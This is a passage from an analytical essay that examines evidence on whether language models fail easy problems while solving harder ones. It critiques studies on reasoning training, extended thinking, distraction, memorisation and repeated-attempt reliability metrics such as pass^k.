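Exam questions allow a more direct comparison because exam results show how many people answered each one correctly. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) introduced LogiEval, a collection of 6,235 logic questions from exams such as the American law school admission test and the Chinese civil service exam. Seven reasoning models from 2025 each scored about 80%.

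Liu and colleagues claim that models show an "inverse difficulty" pattern, solving problems that people find hard but failing problems of medium difficulty. They base this on a comparison at five levels of human accuracy, with only seven model answers at each level.

| People who got it right | Model answers that were right |
|---|---|
| 18% | 6 of 7 |
| 31% | 0 of 7 |
| 41% | 7 of 7 |
| 63% | 0 of 7 |
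| 85% | 7 of 7 |

These results are irregular, but if anything the models do slightly better where people do better. The failures at the 31% level are not very surprising, since seven people who each had a 31% chance of success would all fail about 7% of the time.

The failures at the 63% level are harder to explain by chance. Seven people who each had a 63% chance of answering correctly would all fail only about one time in a thousand. But seven is also the number of models, so this row may represent a single question that every model got wrong, as they would if its answer key were faulty.

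The statistical tests are inconclusive. Seven people with an 85% chance each would all succeed about a third of the time. Yet Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for the models' perfect score at the 85% level, which would make that score almost impossible to get by chance.

Another doubtful figure is the 18.3% of problems that Liu and colleagues say every model failed. For any question type, the share that every model fails can't be larger than the share that the best model fails. Adding up these limits over LogiEval's ten types gives a maximum of about 15%.

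Single questions that people answer better than a model are easy to find. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quiz questions, gives one that 67% of people got right. The answer was "lantern", but GPT-4o often answered incorrectly, for example with "torch". To show that models fail at medium difficulty and succeed on harder questions, LogiEval would need a curve based on hundreds of questions at each level. It has enough questions for this, and human results for them.

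### Research mathematics and simple games

In 2026, the most striking contrast between hard and easy tasks was between the benchmarks FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level math problems that very few people can solve. ARC-AGI-3 places the player in small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People have solved all the environments.

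In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The same month, ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on that benchmark. This was still more than double the July record of 30.2%, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

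Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to connect models to the games. It scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. So the gap between the two benchmarks may have come more from trouble keeping track of a long game than from trouble working out its rules.

Even a lasting gap would be weaker evidence of inconsistency than an easy-hard pair. In the Pokémon pair, the hard problem contains the easy one, but proving a theorem doesn't require working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. A model that can do only the mathematics may fail at the game only because it lacks a skill the game requires.

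Games seem easier than research mathematics because nearly everyone learns to explore and experiment as a child, while few people learn advanced mathematics. As with square roots and complex numbers, a language model may not have learned these skills in the order people do.

The same caution applies when Vendrow and colleagues contrast graduate-level science questions with mistakes about pronouns. Such contrasts are a good reason not to assume that a model can do everything people find easier than research mathematics. Researchers could test for hard-easy inconsistency in the games by removing some rules or obstacles from an environment that a model has solved. If the model failed the simpler version more often, it would be failing at a game even though it had already shown the skills needed to solve it.

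## What reasoning training and longer thinking change

If a model fails problems that should be easy for it, its developers can train it on harder examples, train it to reason before it answers, or let it write more before it answers. A reasoning model often differs from an ordinary model in all three ways, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference matters. The most direct evidence is about training on harder examples.

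### Training on harder examples

Yang and colleagues took 2,500 easy and 2,500 hard problems from GSM8K's training set, judging difficulty by the number of steps. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on sets of 2,500 of these problems, varying the share of hard ones. They trained the model three times on each set and measured its consistency.

Both CS and RCS generally rose with the share of hard problems, but a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy problems made the model more consistent than hard problems alone.

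Unlike CS, RCS doesn't automatically rise with easy accuracy, so the rise in both scores is some evidence that harder training data also changed which easy problems the model failed. But the harder training sets also contained more worked reasoning to learn from, because problems with more steps have longer solutions. And the advantage of the 80% mix was measured in only three training runs per mix, with one small model.

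Yang and colleagues also tried harder examples without training, by putting one to four solved problems in the prompt of the instruction-tuned model Llama3-8B-Instruct. The model was more consistent when the examples were hard than when they were easy, and when there were more of them. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so if the model solved more easy problems this way, it already had the skills to solve them.

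Kordi and colleagues are more pessimistic about training on hard examples. They used six sets of questions, including GSM8K, MATH, science questions for schoolchildren and long murder mysteries. For each set, they estimated the difficulty of every question with a Rasch model, using published results from 4,354 to 5,870 language models. The ranking of questions by difficulty hardly changed when they used a random quarter of the models.

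They then divided each set into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned a model on one group, tested it on the other nine, and compared its results with those from before fine-tuning. They did this for every group and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training on one group of questions mostly helped with groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and when the gap was large, the model sometimes did worse than before training. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, training on the easiest group helped with other easy groups but not with the harder half.

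These results seem to contradict Yang and colleagues', but the two experiments differ in several ways.

One difference is that Kordi and colleagues' hardest questions are the ones that most models fail, and some of these are easy for people. The hardest tenth of one set includes a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It speeds up, but Llama3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got this wrong. Training on such questions is different from training on problems with more steps.

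The amount of training data also differs. Kordi and colleagues had 1,319 GSM8K problems, so each group contained about 132, compared with Yang and colleagues' 2,500. On GSM8K, Kordi and colleagues found that training carried over moderately well between difficulty levels for Qwen models but hardly at all for Llama models. Yang and colleagues got their positive result with a Llama model, so the larger training set may have mattered.

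Some of the losses may also come from the style of the training solutions rather than the difficulty of the problems. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the official solutions to MATH problems, every model got much worse, so they switched to correct solutions written by language models. If style caused that drop, it may also have lowered some scores on the other sets. But style alone wouldn't explain why the losses grew with the gap in difficulty.

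Finally, Kordi and colleagues measure accuracy on easy questions, while CS gives more weight to easy problems whose hard versions the model solves. A model could therefore get slightly worse at easy problems overall and still become more consistent, if most of its failures were on problems whose hard versions it also fails.

Kordi and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that improving a model on hard questions doesn't reliably improve it on easy ones. They conclude more broadly that good results on hard benchmarks don't guarantee good results on easy ones. The experiment doesn't show this, because a model may gain nothing on easy questions and still answer far more of them correctly than hard ones. Kordi and colleagues also recommend training on a range of difficulties, which fits Yang and colleagues' result with the 80% mix, but they didn't test any mixes themselves.

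Neither experiment involved training a model to reason at length. Kordi and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens (small pieces of text), which is less than a page. They cite a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues that used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. In that study, training on the hardest examples worked better than training on all of them. This result is about overall performance, so it doesn't show whether the model still failed easy problems.

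### Thinking longer before answering

Some models have a setting called extended thinking, which makes them write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing the same model with the setting on and off shows what the additional thinking does.

Tang (2026) did this in *BrainBench* with two models from early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark's 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories, are meant to be trivial for people. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The right answer is to drive, because the agency needs the car. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call their provider.

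Extended thinking raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6. But when Tang tested a Chinese translation of the questions, the models did worse with extended thinking than without it.

| Model | English, standard | English, extended thinking | Chinese, standard | Chinese, extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% | 70.7% | 65.7% |
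| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

Extended thinking lowered average accuracy across the two languages by 0.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6. So the gain in English is weak evidence that longer thinking helps with easy questions of this kind.

Tang describes an "overthinking paradox", in which longer thinking helps with some categories of question but leads the model to abandon a correct first answer on others. For example, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 26.7 points on questions that invite common misconceptions about physics.

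These category results are based on very few answers. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its table of results has 300 responses per model for 100 questions, which is three runs. Each category then has only 15 responses per model, so one response changes the score by 6.7 points, and the fall of 26.7 points is a difference of four responses.

Each drop that Tang highlights also occurred in only one of the two models. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no change on the physics questions. It lost 20 points on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word, such as "exactly" as opposed to "at least", but GPT-5.4 gained 13.3 points on them. The largest gains occurred in both models. On questions where a remark is really a request or sarcasm, GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 33.3. Both gained 20 points on questions that contain their answer. So there is better evidence that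 thinking helps with some kinds of easy question than that it hurts with others.

Tang also measured the share of questions each model got right in every run. This share was always lower than accuracy, by 10.3 points on average across the eight models.

| Model | Accuracy | Right in every run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 6.3 |
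| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% | 12.7 |

Extended thinking didn't make the models' answers more repeatable. The gap between accuracy on a single run and accuracy on every run stayed the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and grew slightly for GPT-5.4. The gap also depends on the number of runs. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 73% chance of getting it right three times in a row but only a 35% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, so the gaps would probably be wider with ten runs.

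Most of the best model's results were stable, however. If Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the same 80.3% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get only 52% of them right in all three runs. It got 74% right in all three, so its failures are concentrated on certain questions. Its totals imply that it failed between 7 and 16 of the 100 questions every time, and trying again wouldn't help much with those.

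Some of these repeated failures may be due to flawed questions. All eight models failed three of the questions in every run, and Tang didn't test them on people, so we don't know whether people find them as easy as intended. In one question, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 meters along the shore, and the model must choose whether to walk or sail there. The official answer is to sail, because the boat has to get there. But someone whose boat is badly damaged might reasonably walk over and ask for help.

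*BrainBench* has no harder versions of its questions either. It shows that models that do well on difficult exams can fail questions that look trivial, but it doesn't show that those models solved a harder problem requiring the same skills.

### Simple puzzles and overthinking

Puzzles that come in different sizes help researchers compare easy and hard versions of the same task. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four of them. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 and ten need 1,023.

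The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same underlying model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did about as well as the reasoning versions, and sometimes better, while writing much less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. On large ones, every model failed.

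The finding that ordinary models can beat reasoning models on easy puzzles comes partly from a comparison that gave both models the same total amount of text and counted a puzzle as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. This favors a model that writes short answers, because it can make more attempts. If an ordinary model solves a puzzle 60% of the time and can make five attempts with the text that a reasoning model needs for one, it will succeed at least once 99% of the time. It would then beat a reasoning model that succeeds on 95% of its attempts, even though the reasoning model would be more reliable for somebody who asks once. So a win in this comparison doesn't by itself show that reasoning makes a model worse at easy problems, although the finding is often taken as evidence of that.

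Shojaee and colleagues also compared ordinary accuracy, which doesn't have this problem, and again found that the models without long reasoning did as well or better on some small puzzles. This suggests that long reasoning adds little when a puzzle is easy. It's weaker evidence that long reasoning does harm, because one more success in 25 attempts raises accuracy by four percentage points.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning to see where correct solutions appeared. On simple puzzles, the reasoning models often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, which the researchers call overthinking. This wastes text but doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. In their detailed analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the early solutions on simple puzzles came from attempts that the model eventually got right.

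*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a published reply, objects to using the number of moves as a measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each one follows from a simple rule. Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, takes far fewer moves but requires more searching. A model may therefore carry out more than a hundred Hanoi moves correctly and still fail a short planning problem.

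A long solution can also fail because of small slips. If a model gets 99.9% of its moves right, it will complete the three-disk Tower of Hanoi 99% of the time but the ten-disk version only 36% of the time, even though it is equally good at choosing each move in both.

The reply tested several models by having them write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Their accuracy was very high. The reply acknowledges that there were too few trials for a firm result, but the test suggests that the models could produce the method and had trouble with the length of the answer.

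This criticism mainly affects the claim that reasoning models collapse on large puzzles and the ranking of different puzzles by difficulty. Within the Tower of Hanoi, larger puzzles are clearly harder. To move ten disks, the solver must first move the top nine out of the way, so the larger puzzle includes the smaller one. Two sizes of the puzzle therefore make an excellent easy-hard pair, with no distracting numbers and only one reasonable reading. Average accuracy fell as the puzzles got larger, as expected. Twenty-five attempts per size would be enough to detect a model doing much better on the larger puzzle of a pair, but could easily miss a smaller reversal, such as a success rate of 0.8 on the larger puzzle and 0.6 on the smaller one.

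Shojaee and colleagues also compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models on mathematics, letting both generate the same amount of text. The two did about equally well on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems. The reasoning versions did better on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, and their advantage was larger on the 2025 AIME. This may mean that reasoning helps more as problems get harder. The models could also have seen the 2024 problems in training, which would help the ordinary versions keep up. This would fit with the fact that people found the 2025 competition easier than the 2024 one, while the models did worse on it.

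### Loops on easy and hard problems

A reasoning model can also get stuck repeating the same text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They counted a response as looping if it repeated the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

Looping depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, and all nine models looped on some problems. At higher temperatures, which developers usually recommend, looping largely disappeared.

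Pipis and colleagues ranked problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8. They took the five easiest and five hardest from each of four 15-problem exams, and then measured looping at temperature 0. Most models looped more on the hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of its responses to easy ones.

A simplified experiment by Pipis and colleagues suggests a reason. They trained a small model to get from a starting point to a goal at the end of one of five paths. In the training examples, each move went towards the goal 70% of the time and back to the start 30% of the time. The model couldn't learn which path was correct, so it should divide the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. That makes going back to the start, at 30%, the most probable move. At temperature 0, the model kept going back and reached the goal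 only 5% of the time, whereas guessing a path would have worked 20% of the time. With shorter paths, it learned to pick the correct one and hardly ever looped.

Two reasoning models from Microsoft's Phi-4 family instead looped more on the easy problems. Pipis and colleagues read the responses and found that these models often worked out the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Their preliminary explanation is that a model can get stuck this way only after it reaches an answer, which it does more often on easy problems.

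This failure becomes more common as problems get easier, but it differs from hard-easy inconsistency because the model had already found the answer and may only have failed to stop writing. Also, "easy" here means that the model itself usually solves the problem, even though AIME problems are difficult for most people.

The Phi-4 family still allows a comparison between stages of training. Phi-4, the original model, hardly looped. Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft trained on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, looped in 43% of its responses at temperature 0. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had some additional reinforcement learning, looped in 45%. Looping therefore appeared when the model learned to imitate long reasoning, and the small amount of reinforcement learning that followed hardly changed the rate. Part of the increase may be due to length, since the original model writes shorter answers,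 which leave less room for repetition.

### The missing before-and-after test

None of these studies tests the same model on easy-hard pairs before and after reasoning training with enough attempts to estimate its chance of solving each problem. The closest is *MATH-Perturb*, which compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with its reasoning version but counts only one answer per problem.

There is direct evidence that harder training examples improve consistency, but it comes from only one small model. The evidence that reasoning training makes a model more consistent, or makes it worse at easy problems, is indirect and comes from average scores, puzzles and loops.

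The three Phi-4 models would suit a direct test. Comparing the first two would show the effect of imitating long reasoning, and comparing the last two would show the effect of adding reinforcement learning. Each model would need at least twenty attempts at every problem, at its developers' recommended temperature, so that loops didn't dominate the results.

The test should measure CS as well as the share of inverted outcomes, since that share can rise simply because reasoning training helps a model solve more of the hard problems.

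## Why a model misses the easier problem

A model may solve a hard problem and fail its easier version for at least four reasons. It may have made a random slip on the easy problem, been distracted by an irrelevant detail, or used a familiar method that doesn't fit. It may also have guessed or remembered the answer to the hard problem, in which case the success is more surprising than the failure. Asking the questions again or changing them slightly can help distinguish these explanations, because the expected results differ.

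### Slips

Yang and colleagues read GPT-4's answers to the five pairs they present as reversed and labeled each error on the easy question.

| Easy question | Right answer | GPT-4's answer | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours each painter worked | 189 | 47.25 | Distraction by redundant information |
| Hallie's hours of dance practice | 5 | 7 | Mismatched data |
| Cost of Jen's travel | $1,000 | $600 | Misread question |
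| Days until the beanstalk passes the window | 3 | 4 | Off-by-one error |
| Kenny's Pokémon cards | 150 | 100 | Miscalculation |

The labels show where each solution went wrong, but they don't explain why GPT-4 made the mistake only on the easy question. Yang and colleagues write that the deeper reasons remain unclear.

The Pokémon card problem is the clearest case of a slip. Kenny started with X cards and sold two-thirds of them at $1.50 each, raising $150. GPT-4 correctly wrote this as 1.5 × (2X/3) = 150, then multiplied both sides by 3/2. The 3/2 cancels the 2/3, which leaves 1.5X = 225, so X = 150. GPT-4 canceled the 2/3 but also multiplied the 1.5 by 3/2, so it got 2.25X = 225 and X = 100.

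On the hard question, GPT-4 instead divided $150 by $1.50 to find that Kenny sold 100 cards, and then solved 2X/3 = 100. This equation has only one fraction, so there were fewer chances to make the same mistake. Similarly, on the hard question in the dancing pair, GPT-4 wrote a separate line for each day and spelled out that Saturday's practice was twice Tuesday's one hour. On the easy question, it went straight to the multiplication and used the wrong day.

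A longer question may therefore lead a model to work in smaller steps. But one answer per question can't show whether the model's method depends on the question or varies between attempts. To find out, researchers could ask the easy question many times and count how often the model uses each method. They could also tell it to start by finding the number of cards sold, and see whether it makes fewer mistakes.

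A failure caused by a random slip should rarely recur, and when it does, the wrong answers should vary. Slips alone also can't produce a reversed pair, where the model solves the harder problem but fails the easier one, because the harder problem's extra steps only add chances to go wrong.

Slips could account for all the ConsisEval math pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo failed the easy problem but solved the hard one. It solved 96.2% of the easy problems, which take three steps each, so if every failure were a slip, it would slip on about 1.3% of steps. At that rate, its 92.8% accuracy on the hard problems would imply about six steps each, which is plausible. If its slips on the two problems were unrelated, it would fail only the easy one in 0.038 × 0.928 = 3.5% of pairs, slightly above the measured 3.0%.

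These averages would be the same if GPT-4 Turbo failed the same 11 easy problems every time and always solved the others. Repeated attempts can distinguish that pattern from occasional failures spread across all the easy problems. If the model had a 3.8% chance of failing each of the 298 easy problems on each attempt, the chance that it would fail any of them on all three of three attempts would be less than 2%.

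Yang and colleagues also report that different models are inconsistent on totally different questions. Slips or weaknesses specific to each model explain this better than faulty questions do, because faulty questions should cause trouble for many models.

### Distraction

Adding steps to a problem can turn a distraction into useful information, as the painters example showed. The harder version may then actually be easier for the model.

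In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) measured how much irrelevant information hurts language models' answers, using 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems that each had one verifiable answer. Every problem had a second version with a red herring, a passage of typically 37 words that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. Akimitsu gave both versions to 38 models, with and without the request "Provide a complete explanation." Each model answered all four forms of each problem five times, at temperature 0. Another model, xAI's Grok 4.3, graded the roughly 45,000 answers, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

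The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't noticeably reduce the drop caused by the red herring.

A loss of this size is enough to make a model more likely to solve the harder problem in some pairs. Suppose a model would normally solve an easy problem 90% of the time and its harder version 80% of the time. If a distraction in the easy problem lowers the model's success rate by 12 percentage points, and the harder version has no distraction, the model will solve the easy problem 78% of the time, slightly less often than the harder one.

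The wrong answers were also hard to recognize. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the final answer followed from the written reasoning in 86% of responses without the red herring and 85% with it. Because the models mostly reasoned coherently towards a wrong answer, someone who checks only for coherence would miss many of these errors.

In a separate conversation, Akimitsu also had each model rate the difficulty of the problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The red herring hurt performance most on the problems the models rated easiest.

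| Difficulty by the model's own rating | Accuracy without red herring | Accuracy with red herring | Loss in points | Never solved without red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 13% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42% |

This pattern arises partly because a red herring can't worsen a model's results on a problem it never solves, and such cases are three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest.

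Across all the data, the loss shrank by 1.8 points for each extra point of rated difficulty. When Akimitsu excluded problems that a model never solved without the red herring, this figure fell to 1.4 and was only borderline significant. When the analysis included only problems that a model solved at least half the time, it fell to 0.9, which could easily be chance. The average loss in that group was 21 points, but this is probably somewhat too high because some of the problems met the threshold through lucky answers.

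There is good evidence that distractions hurt models on problems they can otherwise solve, but weaker evidence that the damage is greatest on easy ones. Problems were also counted as easy based on the models' own ratings, which were only weakly correlated with accuracy (−0.19). Even without a red herring, the models failed a third of the problems they rated easiest.

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. Models that reason by default lost about as many points as the others.

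| Type of model | Accuracy without red herring | Accuracy with red herring | Loss in points | Loss as a share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default (17 models) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The differences in points are small enough to be chance. But the reasoning models started with more correct answers and lost a smaller share of them. That share seems more relevant to hard-easy inconsistency, which is about failures on problems a model should be able to solve. It is still only a hint that reasoning protects against these failures, because the last group has just five models, which may be weaker for other reasons.

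Reasoning did affect how consistently models answered. When the red herring was present, models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often over the five runs, while models without a reasoning mode changed theirs slightly less often. The two groups differed by about one change of answer in every six sets of five runs. A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer may therefore be distracted rather than unable to solve the problem.

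Researchers can test for distraction in an easy-hard pair by asking both questions with and without unneeded information. If distraction explains the failure, removing that information should raise accuracy on the easy problem, and adding equally useless information to the hard problem should lower accuracy there. About 140 attempts at each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 78%.

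### A familiar method in the wrong place

A model may also recognize a problem and apply the usual method without checking that it fits. Huang and colleagues looked for this among the hard versions in *MATH-Perturb* that a model failed despite solving the original or the simple version. They inspected 20 such errors per model and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorized methods. With samples this small, the true shares could be from about 20% to 65% for o1-mini and from 10% to 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence that the two models differ.

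In the seating problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the three presenters must sit in consecutive seats. But it did not account for the order in which they present, so it answered 1/12, the answer to the original problem, instead of 1/36. This error caused three of its ten failures in 20 attempts.

o1-mini failed the hard version of the rounding equation in five of 20 attempts, each time by giving two solutions, 10 and 13, when the problem asks only for the smallest. Huang and colleagues attribute this to memorization too, because the original problem asks for all solutions. Careless reading could also explain it, since many math problems ask for every solution.

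Answers that match the original problem's answer are clearer evidence, but they were less common, making up 15% of o1-mini's errors on the hard versions and 8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before asking for the hard version. With this example, o1-mini solved 24 hard versions that it had failed without it, but failed 24 that it had solved. The solution may have misled the model in some of those cases. But the comparison used one answer per problem in each condition, so some of the changes must be due to chance. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the example helped on 57 problems and hurt on 27.

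All of these failures are on the harder version, because the easier one was familiar. A model can fail the easier version for the same reason if the harder one is familiar. For example, if a model had seen the question about presenters in a specific order many times in training, but never the simpler question about three people in consecutive seats, it might answer 1/36 to the simpler question. Models fail the altered puzzles described earlier, such as the one about the infertile rabbits, in the same way.

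In ConsisEval and *MATH-Perturb*, by contrast, the easy problems come from well-known public collections and the hard ones were new. A familiar method is therefore unlikely to explain why a model solves the hard problem but fails the easy one on either benchmark, unless the easy problem resembles some other common problem.

The painters question may be such a case. Many word problems give a team's total work and ask for each member's share, so GPT-4 may have divided by four because it learned that pattern. We could test this by leaving the number of painters unspecified and mentioning that the mansion has four bedrooms. The error should mostly disappear if it comes from the learned pattern, but GPT-4 should still misuse the four if any irrelevant number can cause the error.

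If a model fails because it applies the method for a familiar problem, it should repeat the same wrong answer, and that answer should be correct for the familiar problem. Models with similar training data should often make the same mistake. Rewording the question so that it no longer resembles the familiar one should make the mistake less frequent.

### Lucky and memorized successes

Lucky guesses on the harder problem are mainly a concern with multiple-choice questions. A model is very unlikely to guess that the answer to an open-ended word problem is 268, but it has a 10% chance of guessing the right option out of ten.

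Weaker models get a larger share of their correct answers by guessing. Suppose a model either knows the answer or picks one of ten options at random. About 1% of its correct answers are lucky guesses if it scores 90%, compared with 44% if it scores 20%. Because models score lower on hard questions, a correct answer to a hard question is weaker evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one.

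Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tested how well correct answers hold up when the options appear in a different order. They focused on Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing out an answer, and compared it with six ordinary language models. The questions included 1,200 from SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, 400 each from its easy, middle and hard groups.

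Each model answered every question eight times, once with the options in their original order, once in reverse, and six times in random orders. If a model was right the first time but wrong any of the seven later times, its correct answer counted as lost.

Among questions with ten options, the two versions of Jev lost 16% and 20% of their correct answers on the easy ones, about 28% on the middle group, and 50% and 53% on the hard ones. On all the hard SuperGPQA questions, five of the six ordinary models lost between 14% and 36% of their correct answers, and GLM-5.3-Flash lost 60%.

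A single failure in seven attempts counts as a loss, so a 50% loss rate doesn't mean that half of the correct answers were lucky guesses. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 52% chance of failing at least once in seven attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is 97.5%, that figure falls to 16%. Jev's results could therefore reflect success probabilities of about 97% on the easy questions and 90% on the hard ones, without any pure guessing.

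A model can also lose a correct answer when it is asked the same question again with the options in the same order. On a larger set of 1,700 questions, including some from law exams, Jev lost 9% of its correct answers when the order stayed the same and 27% to 28% when it changed. Most of its losses after reordering therefore came from sensitivity to the order. GLM-5.3-Flash lost 42% when the order stayed the same and 48% when it changed, so its answers were unstable either way.

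A model can get lucky on a harder problem and make a mistake on an easier one that it can usually solve. This probably happened when Qwen3-8B solved the multiple-choice problem about a complex number and failed the one about a square root, since rewording the two problems usually reversed the results.

A model may also solve a hard problem because it saw the answer in training. Changing the numbers is a good test of this, and Huang and colleagues' simple versions mostly change only the numbers. MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's public training set but only 7% of their simple versions. On problems from MATH's test set, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple versions. It must have solved many of the training problems only because it had seen them. But o1-mini solved 94% of the training-set originals and 93% of their simple versions, so there is little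 sign that it needed to remember the answers.

Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation for Yang and colleagues' own results, because their hard problems were still new at the time.

### Sorting a single case

Someone who has seen a model solve a hard problem and fail its easier version can look for the cause in five steps.

1. Ask both questions again about 80 times each, in fresh conversations and at the model's usual settings. Leave out the attempts that first drew attention to the pair, since they would bias the result. If the model nearly always solves the easy problem, its failure was a slip. If it usually fails the hard problem, its success was lucky. The pair is reversed if the model does clearly worse on the easy problem, for example 60% against 80%. For multiple-choice questions, repeat the test with the options in different orders.

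2. Solve the easy problem by hand and compare the result with the answer key. If the key is wrong, or the model's answer fits another reasonable reading of the question, the model hasn't failed. Also check that the hard problem really requires every step of the easy one.

3. Remove any numbers or conditions that the easy problem doesn't need, and add some to the hard problem. If the model then does better on the easy problem and worse on the hard one, distraction is the likely cause.

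4. Reword both questions with new names and a new setting, but keep the numbers and the steps. If the model now solves the easy problem, something about the original wording caused the failure. If its wrong answer was also the correct answer to a well-known problem, it probably used a familiar method in the wrong place.

5. Test for leakage by changing the numbers in the hard problem, without making the calculation harder. If the success rate drops sharply, the model was probably remembering the answer.

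Steps 3 to 5 need about as many attempts per version as the first step, and more if the effect is small. Each version should make only one change, because rewording a question may also remove its distraction, and then it's unclear which change helped.

None of the five pairs that Yang and colleagues present as reversed clearly passes all of these checks. In three pairs, the easy question is flawed or contains a distraction. GPT-4 attempted the other two, about Pokémon cards and dancing, too few times to show that they are reversed.

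## What inconsistency shows about reliability that accuracy does not

Suppose two models both have 90% accuracy on the same questions. The first always fails the same tenth of them and always solves the rest. The second has a 90% chance of solving any question on each attempt. If both models answer every question ten times, the first will get 90% of the questions right on all ten attempts, but the second will get only about 35% of them (0.9¹⁰) right on all ten.

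Someone who asks ten different questions once each wouldn't notice the difference, because either model has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. The difference matters to someone who gives a model the same job every day. The first model will either always get that job right or always get it wrong, and a few trials will show which. The second will get it wrong about one day in ten, but asking again will usually fix the error.

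### Measures that require every attempt to succeed

Researchers tell the two models apart using pass^k ("pass hat k"), a metric that *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for testing customer-service agents. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as changing an order, as well as writing text. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds.

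If a model attempts a task several times, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%. Every group of three contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%.

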